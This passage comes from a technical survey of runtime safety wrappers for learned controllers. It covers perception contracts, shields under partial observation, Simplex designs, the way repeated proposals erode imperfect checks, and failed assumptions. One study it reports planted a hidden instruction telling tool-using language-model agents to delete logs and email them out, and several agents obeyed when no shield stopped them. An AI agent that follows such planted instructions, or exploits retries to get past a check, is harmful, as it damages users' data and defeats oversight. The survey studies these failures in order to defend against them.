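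This doesn't prove that the aircraft lands safely, because the safety proof needs every estimate to conform. In 30 simulated landings under accepted conditions, about 410 of 30,000 estimates fell outside the contract, an average of 14 per landing. The aircraft stayed in the boxes every time, but one flight left the computed set of paths. Those 30 successes show with 95 percent confidence only that at least 90 percent of such landings are safe. Li and colleagues warn that the sampling result applies only if the images in service come from the same distribution as the samples.

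### Using a perception contract while the system runs

A perception contract gives the possible estimates for each true state, but a running system has an estimate and needs the possible true states. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore reverses the contract to find the states that could have produced a given estimate. The controller then acts as if the most dangerous of these were the true state. For the car with the 3-metre bound, a report of 33 metres means the true distance could be as little as 30, so the car behaves as if it were 30 metres from the edge. This has the same effect as raising the threshold by 3 metres.

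The method was tested on a simulated cruise control system that has to keep a car in its lane and avoid the car in front. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54, but with the real vision networks it failed in 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and increased the average journey time by 2.8 percent.

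In the other 12, the method's set of possible states did not include the true state, so the safety theorem's assumption was false. The reversed contract was a neural network trained on 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. In tests, its set of possible states included the true one 91.2 percent of the time. The correction clearly helps, but its guarantee depends on this second learned component, which nobody has verified.

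### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Each part of a system may need a different kind of evidence. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that attaches a probability and a confidence level to each contract and calculates what follows for the whole system. It accepts three kinds of evidence:

- A proof, which the proof assistant Lean checks, gives a probability of 1.
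- Simulated tests give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds, calculated with a Clopper–Pearson interval.
- An assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification, gives whatever probability the engineer enters.

If two contracts hold with probabilities of at least *p*₁ and *p*₂, both hold with probability at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, even if their failures are related. The confidence in this combined bound is the product of the two contracts' confidence levels, assuming the evidence for each is independent.

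The first case study is an emergency braking system that must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a learned camera system, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees an error of at most 0.1 metres if the car in front is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees the same if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both manufacturers' conditions hold, the middle reading is the radar's, the laser's or one between them, so its error is at most 0.1 metres whatever the camera reports.

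These conditions held in about 35 percent of the simulated situations, which needed no tests, so the tool used its eight hours of simulation on the rest. The results showed that the distance is accurate throughout a run with probability at least 95.59 percent. Vin and colleagues proved that the controller brakes fully when the reported distance falls below a threshold that allows for the 0.1-metre error. They assumed that the brakes then work as specified with probability at least 99 percent. Together, these give a lower bound of 95.59 + 99 − 100 = 94.59 percent for the whole system, with 99.8 percent confidence.

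Testing the perception system in all conditions for eight hours gave only 91.55 percent, and the combined method exceeded that within 15 minutes. The combined method does better because it relies on the manufacturers' sensor specifications, so its higher figure is unfounded if a sensor doesn't meet its specification.

In the second case study, a drone flies along a wall in the wind. Its sensors and motors were within their rated conditions in 53 percent of situations, so the tool simulated only the other 47 percent. After eight hours, the combined method gave a bound of 99.81 percent and testing the whole drone gave 99.61 percent, both with 99.9 percent confidence. No simulation failed with either method, so the bounds differ only because the combined method covered 3,718 situations and testing the whole drone covered 1,752.

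Writing the proofs for the braking system by hand took a long time. Claude Code, an AI tool, wrote the proofs for the drone in a few minutes. The safety argument doesn't depend on trusting the AI, because ScenicProver generates the statements to prove and Lean checks each proof.

Tests are much weaker evidence when the acceptable risk is very low. To show with 99.9 percent confidence that a contract holds with probability 99.9999 percent, an engineer would need about 6.9 million simulations without a failure. At the drone study's rate of about 16 seconds each, that would take more than three and a half years on the same computer. The result would also apply only to the simulation, since Vin and colleagues leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work.

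## What can a wrapper guarantee when it cannot see the true state?

Suppose the car is travelling towards the cliff at 20 metres per second, 110 metres from the edge. As before, it needs 40 metres to stop on a dry road and 100 on ice. On a dry road, it can safely hold its speed for another second. On ice, that would leave it 90 metres from the edge and unable to stop in time, so it has to brake now.

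If a car's sensors give the same readings on black ice as on dry road, the wrapper has no basis for treating the two differently. Letting the car hold its speed is dangerous on ice, while making it brake is unnecessary on a dry road. The wrapper receives only evidence about the true state, a condition engineers call *partial observation*.

### The limit on telling two states apart

Sensors usually provide some evidence. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on what a wrapper can do with it. For the car, the limit involves three numbers:

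- *α* is the probability that the wrapper admits a dangerous action when the road is icy.
- *β* is the probability that it refuses to let the car hold its speed when the road is dry.
- *δ* is the *total variation distance* between the readings on the two roads. For any event, such as "the sensor reports a glossy surface", one can compare its probability on a dry road with its probability on ice. The distance is the largest such difference. It is 0 if both roads produce every reading equally often, and 1 if the readings always reveal which road it is.

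The theorem states that

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1

The proof compares two cases. On a dry road, the wrapper lets the car hold its speed with probability 1 − *β*. On ice, holding speed is dangerous, so the wrapper allows it with probability at most *α*. The wrapper decides only from the readings, so these two probabilities can differ by at most *δ*. Therefore 1 − *β* − *α* ≤ *δ*, which rearranges to the theorem.

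Suppose the sensor reports a glossy surface on 10 percent of dry roads and 40 percent of icy ones, a distance of 0.3. If the wrapper lets the car hold its speed unless the sensor reports a glossy surface, it wrongly refuses on 10 percent of dry roads and wrongly admits on 60 percent of icy ones. The two error rates and the distance add up to 1, the minimum for any rule, so no rule with 10 percent wrongful refusals can bring wrongful admissions below 60 percent. To cut wrongful admissions to 1 percent, the wrapper would have to refuse on at least 69 percent of dry roads.

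More evidence helps if it is new. Twenty independent readings would raise the distance to 0.91. A wrapper that refused when five or more of them were glossy would then be wrong on about 4 percent of dry roads and 5 percent of icy ones. But twenty pictures of the same patch of road are hardly independent. A brief test of the brakes would reveal more, and such tests count as evidence in the theorem. If no reading or test can distinguish the two states, the distance stays at 0 however long the car observes.

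Wan and colleagues point out that supervisory control theory already contained this extreme case, in which a supervisor cannot enforce a rule that demands conflicting decisions after histories it cannot tell apart. Their theorem also covers the loss that comes from partial evidence, for any kind of sensor and any admission rule.

### Staying safe without resolving the doubt

The theorem doesn't make safe operation impossible. Wan and colleagues describe three ways to live with it:

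- Engineers can exclude the dangerous state by design. If they heat the road so that ice cannot form, the wrapper no longer has to detect ice, though the guarantee then depends on the heating.
- The wrapper can admit only actions that are safe in every state it hasn't excluded. At 150 metres, the car may hold its speed for a second on either surface. At 110 metres, it must brake on either.
- If no proposed action is safe in all the remaining states, the wrapper can use the fallback. A drone in cloud may not know whether a mast is to its left or its right, so it can safely turn neither way, but it may have a verified manoeuvre for climbing clear. Earlier actions must have kept that manoeuvre available.

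These are the only options if the wrapper must plan for the worst remaining state. An engineer who accepts a limited risk can also let the wrapper act on probabilities.

### Acting on a set of possible states

A wrapper can use a *confidence set*, a set of states that contains the true state with a stated probability. As with the reversed perception contract, the wrapper admits only actions that are safe in every state in the set, so they are safe whenever the set contains the true state.

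Suppose the car is on a dry road, and its sensors put it 60 to 70 metres from the edge at 19 to 21 metres per second. In the worst case, after another second at the same speed, it would have 39 metres left and need 44.1 to stop, so the wrapper makes it brake. If better sensors narrow the ranges to 64 to 66 metres and 19.9 to 20.1 metres per second, it would have at least 43.9 metres left and need at most 40.4 to stop, so the wrapper lets it hold its speed. Narrowing the set of possible states never rules out an action the wrapper already allowed, so better sensing makes the wrapper more permissive. Safety depends on how often the true state falls outside that set.

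The stated probability must therefore apply to the whole state. If a state has 13 quantities, each with its own 95 percent interval, and their errors are independent, all 13 intervals contain the true values only 51 percent of the time. Dividing the permitted 5 percent chance of error among the 13, as in the earlier wind example, widens each interval from 1.96 to 2.89 standard errors on either side if the errors are normally distributed.

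The probability must also cover the whole run. If a set has an independent 5 percent chance of missing the true state at each step, the chance of at least one miss in 100 steps is 99.4 percent, and one miss may be enough to admit a fatal action. Wan and colleagues recommend a *confidence sequence*, a series of sets constructed so that, with 95 percent probability, every set contains the true state. If the wrapper then finds the common safe actions by exact calculation, the risk of an accident is at most 5 percent plus the risk that the original safety argument fails. This bound still holds if the learned component is replaced, provided the sets are valid whatever actions the component chooses.

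*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies a similar idea to filters that adjust continuous movements. The filter uses the estimated state but enlarges each obstacle by a bound on the estimation error. If that bound holds throughout the run with a given probability, the true state stays safe with at least that probability.

### Shields that keep track of where the agent could be

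A *partially observable MDP* is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state. Each state produces each observation with a fixed probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) combines shields for such models with deep reinforcement learning. The shield tracks the *belief support*, the set of states the agent could be in. After each action, it finds every state the agent could have reached and discards those that could not have produced the new observation.

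Suppose a robot starts on square 1 of a corridor with a trap on square 5, and each move takes it one or two squares. After one move to the right, it is on square 2 or 3. A second move to the right would be safe from square 2 but could end in the trap from square 3, so the shield forbids it. If the robot then detects a door that exists only beside square 2, the shield rules out square 3 and allows the move.

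The shield's rules come from a safety game like the water tank's, except that each position is a set of possible states. The shield allows an action only if every set that could result is recoverable. Absolute safety depends only on which states are possible, so the engineer has to list every possible transition and observation but doesn't need their probabilities.

Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six grid tasks. A learning agent without the shield broke the safety rules in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes, while an agent with it never did. When they switched the shield off abruptly after 1,000 episodes, the agent averaged 1,867 violations, but phasing it out reduced this to 27. Giving the agent the list of possible states without the shield wasn't enough, because it still had to make unsafe moves to learn that they were unsafe.

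In one of these tasks, the agent has to escape a faster robot and can scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the shield blocked two directions because the other robot might have been nearby, the agent scanned, which reduced the number of possible states. The shield didn't steer the agent toward the exit, though, and an agent choosing randomly among the allowed actions escaped only 8 percent of the time.

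The method takes a lot of computation because *n* states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets. The computation took less than a second for the fully observed water tank, which has 602 states, but ran out of time for a partially observed maze with 401 states. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the maze into smaller areas and computes a shield for each. The agent may take only actions that all these shields allow. Computing these shields took 1,605 seconds for the 401-state maze, and cut the time for a 257-state maze from 6,314 seconds to 1,504.

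Ignoring probabilities causes another problem when the observations come from a neural network. If the network can mistake any position for any other, even once in a million images, the shield can never rule out a possible state and may block almost everything. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) therefore estimates how often the network makes each error and puts a confidence interval around each rate. Its shield keeps a range of *beliefs*, which are probability distributions over the possible states, and allows an action only if it is sufficiently likely to be safe under every belief in the range.

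For the glossy-road sensor, the data might put the probability of a matt reading between 0.85 and 0.95 on dry road and between 0.5 and 0.7 on ice. If the two surfaces were equally likely at first, the probability of ice after one matt reading is between 34 and 45 percent. A shield that requires 95 percent certainty that the road is dry uses the upper bound on the probability of ice, so it lets the car hold its speed only after 16 matt readings in a row, assuming the readings are independent.

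Scarbro and Mangal found that this approach improved safety over existing shields on four tasks, including the taxiing aircraft described earlier. The version with a guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version, which samples possible beliefs instead of enclosing them all, could handle larger models but has no guarantee.

### Moving to find out more

A cautious wrapper can leave a robot safe but stuck, unless the robot looks for better evidence. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) combines a *belief-space filter* with a learned controller that gathers information. The filter represents the robot's belief as thousands of particles, each a possible state. It makes the smallest change to the robot's controls that keeps a chosen share of the particles out of danger until the next measurement.

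In one test, a robot had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden area, using only noisy measurements of its distance from an antenna. The table shows the results of 100 simulations for each combination of controllers.

| Controllers | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeking only | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| Goal-seeking and filter | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| Goal-seeking and information gathering | 97% | 41% | 40% |
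| All three | 95% | 98% | 95% |

The filter kept the robot safe but usually left it stuck, because the robot's belief about its position was too imprecise to reach the goal safely. The information-gathering controller first moved the robot away from the goal to locate itself. Vahs and colleagues also tested the system on a floating robot that located itself by bumping into walls. It tracked 8,000 particles and updated the filter 50 times a second.

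The guarantee applies to each interval between measurements, so it is weaker for a whole run. With five measurements a second, a ten-second run has 50 intervals. If each is safe with probability 0.99, the bound for the run is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent. A 99 percent guarantee for the run requires 99.98 percent for each interval, which takes at least about 5,000 particles. The proof also assumes that the particles are independent samples from the correct belief, and that a new measurement never makes the estimated risk jump too high. Vahs and colleagues never observed such a jump in their tests, but they didn't prove that it cannot happen.

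Inference is harder when another agent benefits from the robot's mistakes. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, studied a simulated vehicle that meets a person who may be a pedestrian, moving at up to 2 metres per second, or a Segway rider, moving at up to 8. The vehicle's safety filter ruled out either possibility when its probability fell below 20 percent, and prepared for the worst movements consistent with what remained. In 1,000 trials, the vehicle was safe 94.3 percent of the time and completed 99.8 percent of its tasks. With a filter that never used its observations to rule out possibilities, it was safe 77.7 percent of the time and completed 37.6 percent of its tasks. Both filters relied on neural approximations, so neither had an absolute guarantee.

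A policy trained to cause failures controlled the person. It learned to move ambiguously, so that the vehicle could not tell what kind of person it was facing. Of a further 20,000 simulations with a stricter setting, 438 ended in a safety failure, and in 338 of those the vehicle had wrongly ruled out the person's actual movements. From these results, Hu certified a safety rate of at least 97.34 percent.

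Hu then trained a classifier to reject starting situations in which the inference was likely to fail. It rejected about 5 percent of all starting situations, and the certified rate for the rest rose to 99.21 percent. A rejected situation needs another safe response, such as returning control to a human driver. The certificate applies only to the simulated opponent and the distribution of starting situations in the tests, so a person who deceives the vehicle differently could cause more failures.

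### Checking a camera with a simple detector

Engineers can also add a sensor whose evidence is strong enough for a proof. Perception Simplex, the design that *Synergistic Simplex* extends, does this for obstacles that a self-driving car's neural network misses. A separate safety layer uses a laser scanner and a conventional program that groups laser points into objects. Its geometry guarantees that it detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

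*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the program's settings. Suppose *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.2 metres. The program is then certain to detect an obstacle half a metre tall within 30 metres. If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it can stop in that distance from 21.9 metres per second, less a margin for reaction time. Below that speed, the safety layer can stop the car even if the network misses the obstacle. For an obstacle 0.3 metres tall, the guaranteed distance is only 10 metres and the speed limit falls to 12.6.

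The detector can establish that an obstacle exists but not which lane it is in, so the car may stop for a vehicle parked safely to one side. *Synergistic Simplex*, from May 2026, reduces these unnecessary stops with two links between the learned system and the safety layer.

One link sends the position of a missed obstacle to the learned planner, which can then propose a way around it. The safety layer checks the new plan and falls back to braking if the plan fails. This link doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the car still either follows a plan that passed the check or brakes.

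The other link lets the safety layer use the network's lane markings. The safety layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. Safety designs normally forbid using unverified information this way. *Synergistic Simplex* permits it only if the lane detector and the learned obstacle detector do not depend on each other's outputs, so that an error in obstacle detection alone cannot mislead the safety layer. The safety layer may not use information that feeds into the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could disable both the detector and its check.

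The guarantee assumes correct lane markings, which the rule does not fully ensure. Two detectors can be independent in this sense and still share an earlier processing stage, and a failure there could corrupt both. In the main experiments, one network produced both outputs from the same camera and laser data. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, the new link can make an accident more likely than in Perception Simplex.

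The researchers tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each system and situation. They made the learned system miss a parked obstacle by replaying the actions it had taken on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system crashed every time, while both Simplex designs always stopped. With the obstacle in the next lane, no system crashed, but Perception Simplex finished the route only once, compared with seven times for the version that used lane markings. Those successful runs took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the learned system alone.

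The network in those tests could not accept corrections to its plan, so the researchers tested the replanning link in another simulator. There, the car got past the missed obstacle and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. They haven't tested the two links together. The proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It still holds for a vehicle that is moving away, because that leaves more room to stop, but not for a pedestrian who steps into the road.

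## Does the guarantee survive when the learned component is replaced or tries again?

Developers often retrain and replace learned components, and repeating a safety proof each time would be slow and expensive. A wrapper seems to make this unnecessary. The proof about the car and the cliff doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so it should also hold for a new controller. Hobbs and colleagues say one of the main benefits of runtime assurance is that verification gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes.

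Wan and colleagues worked out when the guarantee survives if the learned component is replaced or tries again. It fails for a common kind of wrapper, which tests each proposed action separately and has a small chance of getting each test wrong.

### Trying again until something passes

Suppose a drone has to cross a wood through one of ten gaps, and all ten are blocked. The only safe action is to hover. Each gap has its own sensor, which wrongly reports a blocked gap as clear 5 percent of the time. The planner proposes the gaps one by one, and the drone flies into the first one reported as clear. If the sensors' errors are independent, all ten gaps are correctly reported as blocked with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the drone crashes with probability 40 percent. With 50 blocked gaps, the probability of a crash is 92 percent.

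This can happen even when the planner isn't adversarial, because many planners try again after a refusal, or generate a batch of candidates and use the best one that passes.

The total risk also depends on how the errors are related. If one camera checks every gap and fog blinds it 5 percent of the time, it misses either all the blockages or none of them, so trying again adds no risk. The risk is highest when no two tests fail at the same time, because the probabilities then add up.

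| Attempts | Errors always coincide | Errors are independent | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64% | 100% |
| 50 | 5% | 92% | 100% |

If engineers limit the planner to ten attempts, they can keep the total risk to at most 5 percent by cutting each test's error rate to 0.5 percent, however the errors are related. Without a limit on attempts, no fixed error rate above zero can keep the total risk that low if the tests are independent.

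### A new component can change the error rate

Usually some proposals are safe, and the risk then depends on what fraction are safe. Suppose a test passes every safe proposal and 5 percent of unsafe ones, and the component keeps trying until one passes. If half its proposals are safe, 4.8 percent of those that pass are unsafe. If one in ten is safe, 31 percent of those that pass are unsafe. Replacing the component with one whose proposals are less often safe therefore raises the risk, even if the test is unchanged.

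*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes the same limit for language models that write programs until one passes a set of tests. More attempts cannot make a wrong program less likely to pass, so they cannot raise accuracy beyond a certain point.

The test's error rate can change too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on programming problems with a fixed set of tests. The tests passed 1.5 percent of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31 percent of those written by the much stronger GPT-4o. *Variation in Verification* (2025), which had language models check each other's answers, offers an explanation. Weak models contradict themselves and make other obvious mistakes, while strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so the error is harder to detect.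 *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) therefore recommends measuring a test's error rate on wrong outputs from the component it will check.

Adding tests helps only if they make different mistakes. In one set of mathematics problems that Iyengar examined, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 percent. On a set of science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter.

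In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) found that training a simulated car's neural controller further sometimes made its safety monitor less effective, because the remaining hazards were increasingly of kinds the monitor could not handle. The monitor used a laser scanner to detect imminent crashes and brake. To measure its effectiveness, they recorded the controller's crashes at several stages of training, then replayed each run with the monitor on to see which crashes it would have prevented.

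Terrosi and colleagues warn that a safer controller can make the whole car less safe. Suppose a controller causes 100 dangerous situations in a million kilometres and the monitor resolves 95 of them, leaving 5 crashes. If a retrained controller causes only 20 over the same distance but the monitor resolves 10 of them, the car crashes 10 times, twice as often as before.

### The whole admitted set has to be safe

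Wan and colleagues' theorem concerns the admitted set as a whole. The set fails if it contains at least one action that is unsafe in the true state. The theorem states that

highest probability, over all possible components, of carrying out an unsafe proposal = probability that the admitted set fails

The first half of the proof shows that the probability on the left cannot be higher than the one on the right. The wrapper carries out a proposal only if it is in the admitted set. If that set contains no unsafe action, the wrapper never carries one out, whatever any component proposes and however often it tries.

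Second, suppose the admitted set contains an unsafe action. One possible component has access to the true state and the admitted set, and proposes an unsafe action whenever the set contains one. The probability that this component acts unsafely therefore equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action.

A real component rarely has that much information, so its actual risk may be lower. But any lower figure would rely on facts about that component, which engineers would have to establish again after every update. In the example of the ten blocked gaps, the admitted set consists of every gap that passes its test, and the probability that it includes at least one blocked gap is 40 percent. The 5 percent figure is correct for each test, but the guarantee depends on the probability that any of the ten tests is wrong.

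The theorem is about whether unsafe proposals are carried out. An action counts as unsafe if nobody has shown that the fallback could still save the system afterwards, and the system may survive such an action by luck. A safe admitted set is therefore necessary to guarantee that no unsafe proposal is carried out, whichever component is used, but a system can avoid accidents without one.

### Adding up the risk over a run

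Suppose the wrapper chooses its admitted sets using the confidence sets described in the previous section. Wan and colleagues prove that the probability of an accident in a run of *T* steps is then at most

*Γ* + *ε*₁ + *ε*₂ + … + *ε*_T + *η*

- *Γ* is the probability that a confidence set misses the true state at any point in the run.
- *ε*ₜ is the probability that, at step *t*, the wrapper admits an action that isn't safe in every state in the confidence set.
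- *η* is the probability that the original safety argument fails, for example because the fallback doesn't work as designed.

An accident requires at least one of these failures, so its probability is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. The bound on each failure's probability must hold for every possible component, so the total bound stays the same even if someone replaces the component mid-run.

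The middle terms can make up most of the bound. Suppose *Γ* is 1 percent, *η* is 0.5 percent, and the wrapper judges actions by running random simulations that miss a danger with probability 0.01 percent at each step. Over 1,000 steps, the miss probabilities add up to 10 percent, and the bound is 11.5 percent.

If the wrapper uses a fixed calculation instead, such as the stopping-distance formula applied to the worst state in the confidence set, every *ε* is zero and the bound falls to 1.5 percent. The calculation involves no chance, so engineers can verify it once, before the system runs. It also gives the same answer on every attempt if the evidence is the same. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state and making the check deterministic.

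The designs in earlier sections are special cases:

- Simplex considers one proposal per step, assumes that it knows the state, and uses a fixed switching rule. *Γ* and every *ε* are zero, so only *η* remains.
- A control barrier function defines a range of allowed actions. In the earlier example, a car 35 metres from the edge could brake at anything from 4 to 8 metres per second squared. The controller can propose any number of other actions without changing that range.
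- A shield lists its admitted set explicitly. With the valve closed at 94 litres, the water tank's shield admits only "closed", however often the agent proposes opening it.

All three withstand repeated attempts if the wrapper knows the true state and the model is correct.

### No other route to the actuators

The proof assumes that every command to the motors, brakes or other actuators passes through the wrapper. If the learned component can bypass the wrapper in 1 percent of runs, and would do something unsafe in half of those, the risk is at least 0.5 percent. A replacement component might do something unsafe in all of those runs, which would raise the risk to at least 1 percent.

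Nesti and colleagues' Simplex systems enforce this rule through the hypervisor that isolates the neural network. Engineers decide in advance which devices each part of the computer may use, and the hypervisor enforces those limits at run time. If the network's part behaves abnormally, the hypervisor can also shut it down and restore a trusted copy.

This makes the hypervisor and the processor part of the safety argument. *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (Bak, Chivukula and colleagues, 2009) points out that even a formally verified wrapper is still exposed to errors in the operating system, the software that connects programs, and the microprocessor. It proposes designing the hardware and software together so that the system keeps working despite such errors.

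### An admitted set the component cannot loosen

The component must also have no way to make the wrapper allow unsafe actions. Some influence is harmless. For example, if a wrapper first computes the set of safe actions and then keeps only those the component suggested, the component can only shrink that set.

A rule that skips the check when the component reports high confidence is dangerous. Suppose a planner reports 99 percent confidence only on easy routes and is nearly always right about them. Skipping the check then saves time and seems to do no harm. But if the next version reports 99 percent confidence for every route, the same unchanged wrapper checks nothing and admits whatever the planner proposes. A wrapper with this rule therefore can't provide a guarantee that covers every component.

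The component's past actions can also affect the evidence, because they determine where the system goes and what its sensors detect. Wan and colleagues note that confidence sets calibrated on runs of one system may therefore not be valid for a new component.

Blocking an action can also change what the component does next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes two systems that behave identically without a wrapper. When a wrapper blocks an action, one system stops safely and the other proposes a new violation. Testing them without the wrapper would not reveal this difference, so engineers have to test the component and wrapper together if their safety argument depends on the component's behaviour.

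### A fallback that works for any component

The proof relies on the fallback only if every earlier admitted set was safe, because the fallback may take over too late after an unsafe action.

A new component may also trigger the fallback much more often. Suppose a car's old controller triggered full braking once a week, and the new one triggers it every minute. The brakes may overheat and weaken, even though the fallback's program is unchanged. The bound on *η* has to hold for every component, so it must cover this case.

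### Seven controllers behind one shield

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) directly tested controller replacement in a simulated file system. The task was to get confirmation and then make an authorised change to protected files. Baheri and Wei computed a shield from 4,000 recorded runs of a simple scripted agent, then used it unchanged with that agent and six controllers based on language models. In about a quarter of the runs, a hidden instruction told the agent to delete important logs and email them out.

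When the shield refused a command, the language model could try again, and the run ended safely after four refusals in a row. A refused command changed none of the facts that the shield checked, so repeating it did not improve its chance of passing. Without the shield, the controllers caused harm in 0 to 84.7 percent of runs, depending on the controller. With it, they caused no harm in 1,050 runs, which puts their average rate of harm below 0.29 percent with 95 percent confidence.

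The controller still affected how often the task succeeded. One model's success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent with the shield, because after a refusal it obtained the confirmation it had skipped. A smaller model began every run with a forbidden command and never completed the task.

For comparison, Baheri and Wei calculated a certificate that covered only the scripted agent. It correctly gave that agent a risk of zero and blocked nothing. When they replaced the agent with one designed to cause harm, the new agent succeeded every time.

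The shield's own certificate stays valid after a change of model only if the environment, the available commands, the permissions, the facts the shield tracks and the definition of harm all stay the same. An upgrade that also gives the model a new tool therefore needs a new certificate.

### When every version needs its own test

If the guarantee depends on the learned component, engineers have to test each new version, and the risk accumulates across versions as it does across repeated proposals.

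Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, address this for AI systems that carry out statistical tests, where the danger is a false positive. Their method tests each version on new simulated data and allows a smaller probability of error each time. For a total of 5 percent, the allowance for version *r* could be

5% × 6/(*π*²*r*²)

This gives 3.04 percent for the first version, 0.76 for the second and 0.34 for the third. The allowances never total more than 5 percent, however many updates there are. In two simulated applications with a 5 percent limit on false positives, the rate reached 9.8 and 18.3 percent when developers deployed every update unchecked. With the new method, it stayed at or below 4.5 percent.

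Sun and colleagues also have a way to avoid retesting. If the AI system can choose only from a fixed list of analyses, engineers can test a rule that counts a false positive whenever any analysis on the list would produce one. If that rule stays within the limit, so does every model that chooses from the list, because the guarantee covers every choice, as it does with the admitted set.

### Several wrappers on different channels

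Wan and colleagues' theorem assumes that every action passes through a single wrapper. If a system has several wrappers, each may admit only actions that are safe alone, but those actions can be unsafe together. For example, a car's brake wrapper might admit hard braking while its steering wrapper admits a sharp turn, and the combination can exceed the tyres' grip and make the car skid.

The wrappers may also have different information. To work out where the car could be, the braking wrapper needs information about what the steering wrapper has allowed, which may depend on sensor readings that only the steering wrapper receives. Wan and colleagues say the risk calculation would have to be redone for such systems, and they leave this problem open.

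## What happens when an assumption in the safety argument is false?

A wrapper can work exactly as proved and still fail to prevent an accident, because the proof covers only situations where its assumptions are true. The contract for the car with a camera assumes that the brakes work as modelled. On a very wet road that assumption is false, so the braking system, like the camera module at night, satisfies its contract whatever happens, including a crash.

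### From the model to the road

Li and colleagues, who described assumptions as a bridge in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, express the bridge as a formula with four elements:

- *m* is the model.
- *x* is the material that engineers used with the model during design, such as training data or records of brake tests.
- *w* is the real system.
- *e* is the set of conditions the system meets in operation.

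A proof establishes an *abstract guarantee*, *Ĝ*, which concerns only *m* and *x*. People who use the system want an *operational guarantee*, *G*, which concerns *w* and *e*. The assumption *A* links all four:

if (*m*, *x*) satisfies *Ĝ*, and (*w*, *e*, *m*, *x*) satisfies *A*, then (*w*, *e*) satisfies *G*

For the car, *Ĝ* is the proved statement that the modelled car always stops in time. *G* is the claim that this car always stops in time on this road. *A* includes the condition that this car's brakes are at least as strong on this road as the modelled brakes.

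The formula works in only one direction, so *G* may still be true when *A* is false. A car that approaches an obstacle slowly enough will stop in time even on a wet road, and its owner may never learn that the model was wrong. A false assumption can therefore go unnoticed until the wrapper has to act at its limit.

Li and colleagues count a statement as an assumption only if it would be true in some possible situations and false in others. They left out statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because nobody could determine whether they had been violated.

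### The car on a wet road

Suppose the car whose monitor checks every 0.1 seconds is approaching a parked lorry instead of the edge of a cliff. The wrapper assumes that full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second, but the road is wet and allows only 5.

The car is travelling at 20 metres per second and is 27.8 metres from the lorry, so it just passes the check. The learned controller accelerates as hard as it can until the next check, when the car is 25.8 metres away and travelling at 20.3 metres per second. The wrapper then brakes fully, at the moment the proof requires. On a dry road, the car would stop just short of the lorry. On the wet road, it needs 41.2 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 12.4 metres per second, or 45 kilometres per hour.

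The impact speed follows from the energy that the brakes remove. The wrapper leaves just enough distance for the modelled braking, *b*, to remove all the car's energy of motion. If the real braking is *b*′, the brakes remove only the share *b*′/*b* over that distance. Energy is proportional to the square of speed, so a car that starts braking at speed *v* hits the obstacle at

*v* × √(1 − *b*′/*b*)

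| Real braking (metres per second, every second) | Impact speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0 |
| 7.9 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 12.4 |
| 2 | 17.6 |

Because of the square root, even small errors matter. If the brakes are 1.25 percent weaker than the model assumes, the car collides at walking pace or faster, and if they are 12.5 percent weaker, it collides at more than a third of its initial speed. A wrapper that lets the learned controller go right up to the limit has no margin for error.

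If an engineer used 5 in the calculation, the wrapper would intervene at 43.2 metres instead of 27.8. The car would then stop in time on the wet road, but on dry roads the wrapper would take over from the learned controller 15 metres earlier than necessary.

### Which assumptions researchers write down

A table like this is possible only because the assumption about the brakes is explicit and includes a number. To find out how often assumptions are stated this way, Li and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance for machines that combine software with physical parts. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees, and labelled each assumption by subject. Some assumptions received several labels, for a total of 637.

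| Subject of the assumption | Share of labels |
|---|---|
| How the model represents the system | 35.5% |
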